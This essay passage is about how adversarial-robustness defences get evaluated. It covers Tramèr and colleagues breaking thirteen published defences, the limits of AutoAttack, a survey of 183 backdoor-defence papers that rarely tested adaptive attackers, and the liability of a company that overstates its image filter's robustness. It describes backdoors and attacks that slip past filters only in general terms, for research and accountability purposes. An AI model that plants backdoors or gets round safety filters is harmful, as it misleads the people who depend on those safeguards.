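In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences using only methods already well known in the field. Several of the papers proposing these defences contained no adaptive attack. Their authors are harder to excuse than those who tried an adaptive attack but chose a poor one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence can hide its gradient even when its designers do their best to avoid this.

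Wang and colleagues were willing to use difficult tests, and had rejected an early version of their dummy-class defence after testing it with AutoAttack. Their mistake was to rely on a standard tool for an unusual design. They saw an advantage in converting "dummy cat" to "cat" outside the network, where the step would hinder real attackers, but an adaptive attack has to assume that the attacker knows about that step. Tramèr's group had warned four years earlier that no automated tool could test every defence, and RobustBench's website invites adaptive attacks for the same reason.

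A good adaptive attack takes time and skill, and it can't be standardised. Checking for signs that an attack is stuck takes much less of both. For example, authors can let the attacker make unlimited changes and see whether the attack succeeds every time. Because such checks take little work, skipping them is hard to defend under the Hand formula wherever a false claim could do serious harm.

Peer review gives authors little reason to look for stronger attacks on their own defences, since each additional attack can only lower the robust accuracy they report and make the paper less impressive. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study had passed review at a leading conference. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found a similar problem in 183 papers on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. The papers came mostly from leading conferences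 between 2018 and 2025, yet their authors almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. Common practice explains this omission but doesn't settle whether it was reasonable, as with the tugs that had no radios.

Most authors responded well when others broke their defences. Tramèr's group contacted all thirteen teams before publishing, and twelve confirmed the results. The group could study every defence because the teams had shared their code. Fort also needed access to the evaluators' program to find the error in the later evaluation. The evaluators would have caught that error before publication if they had compared each altered picture with the original, but they too had skipped a quick check. They have since adopted a separate program that tests the saved pictures.

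A mistaken paper can waste other researchers' time, but Tramèr and colleagues didn't believe that any system in use relied on the thirteen defences, so there was probably no harm to compensate. Publishing a method with its code also lets others find the fault before anyone depends on it.

The situation is different when a company uses such a claim to sell a product, because customers rely on it. Suppose the company advertises that its filter for banned images stops 80% of deliberately altered ones, but the true figure is 30%. Customers expect 200 of every 1,000 altered images to get through, but 700 do. They may have laid off human moderators because of the advertised figure, and they can't correct it if the company keeps the model secret.

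Such a company could not defend itself today by showing that the filter had passed AutoAttack, since the tool's limits are well documented. It would need to pay people with no stake in the result to try to break the filter, and give them full access to it. If they made a serious attempt and failed, and someone later broke the filter with a wholly new attack, the company would have a good defence. It should still advertise the result as accuracy under the attacks tried, unless it has a proof that covers all possible attacks.
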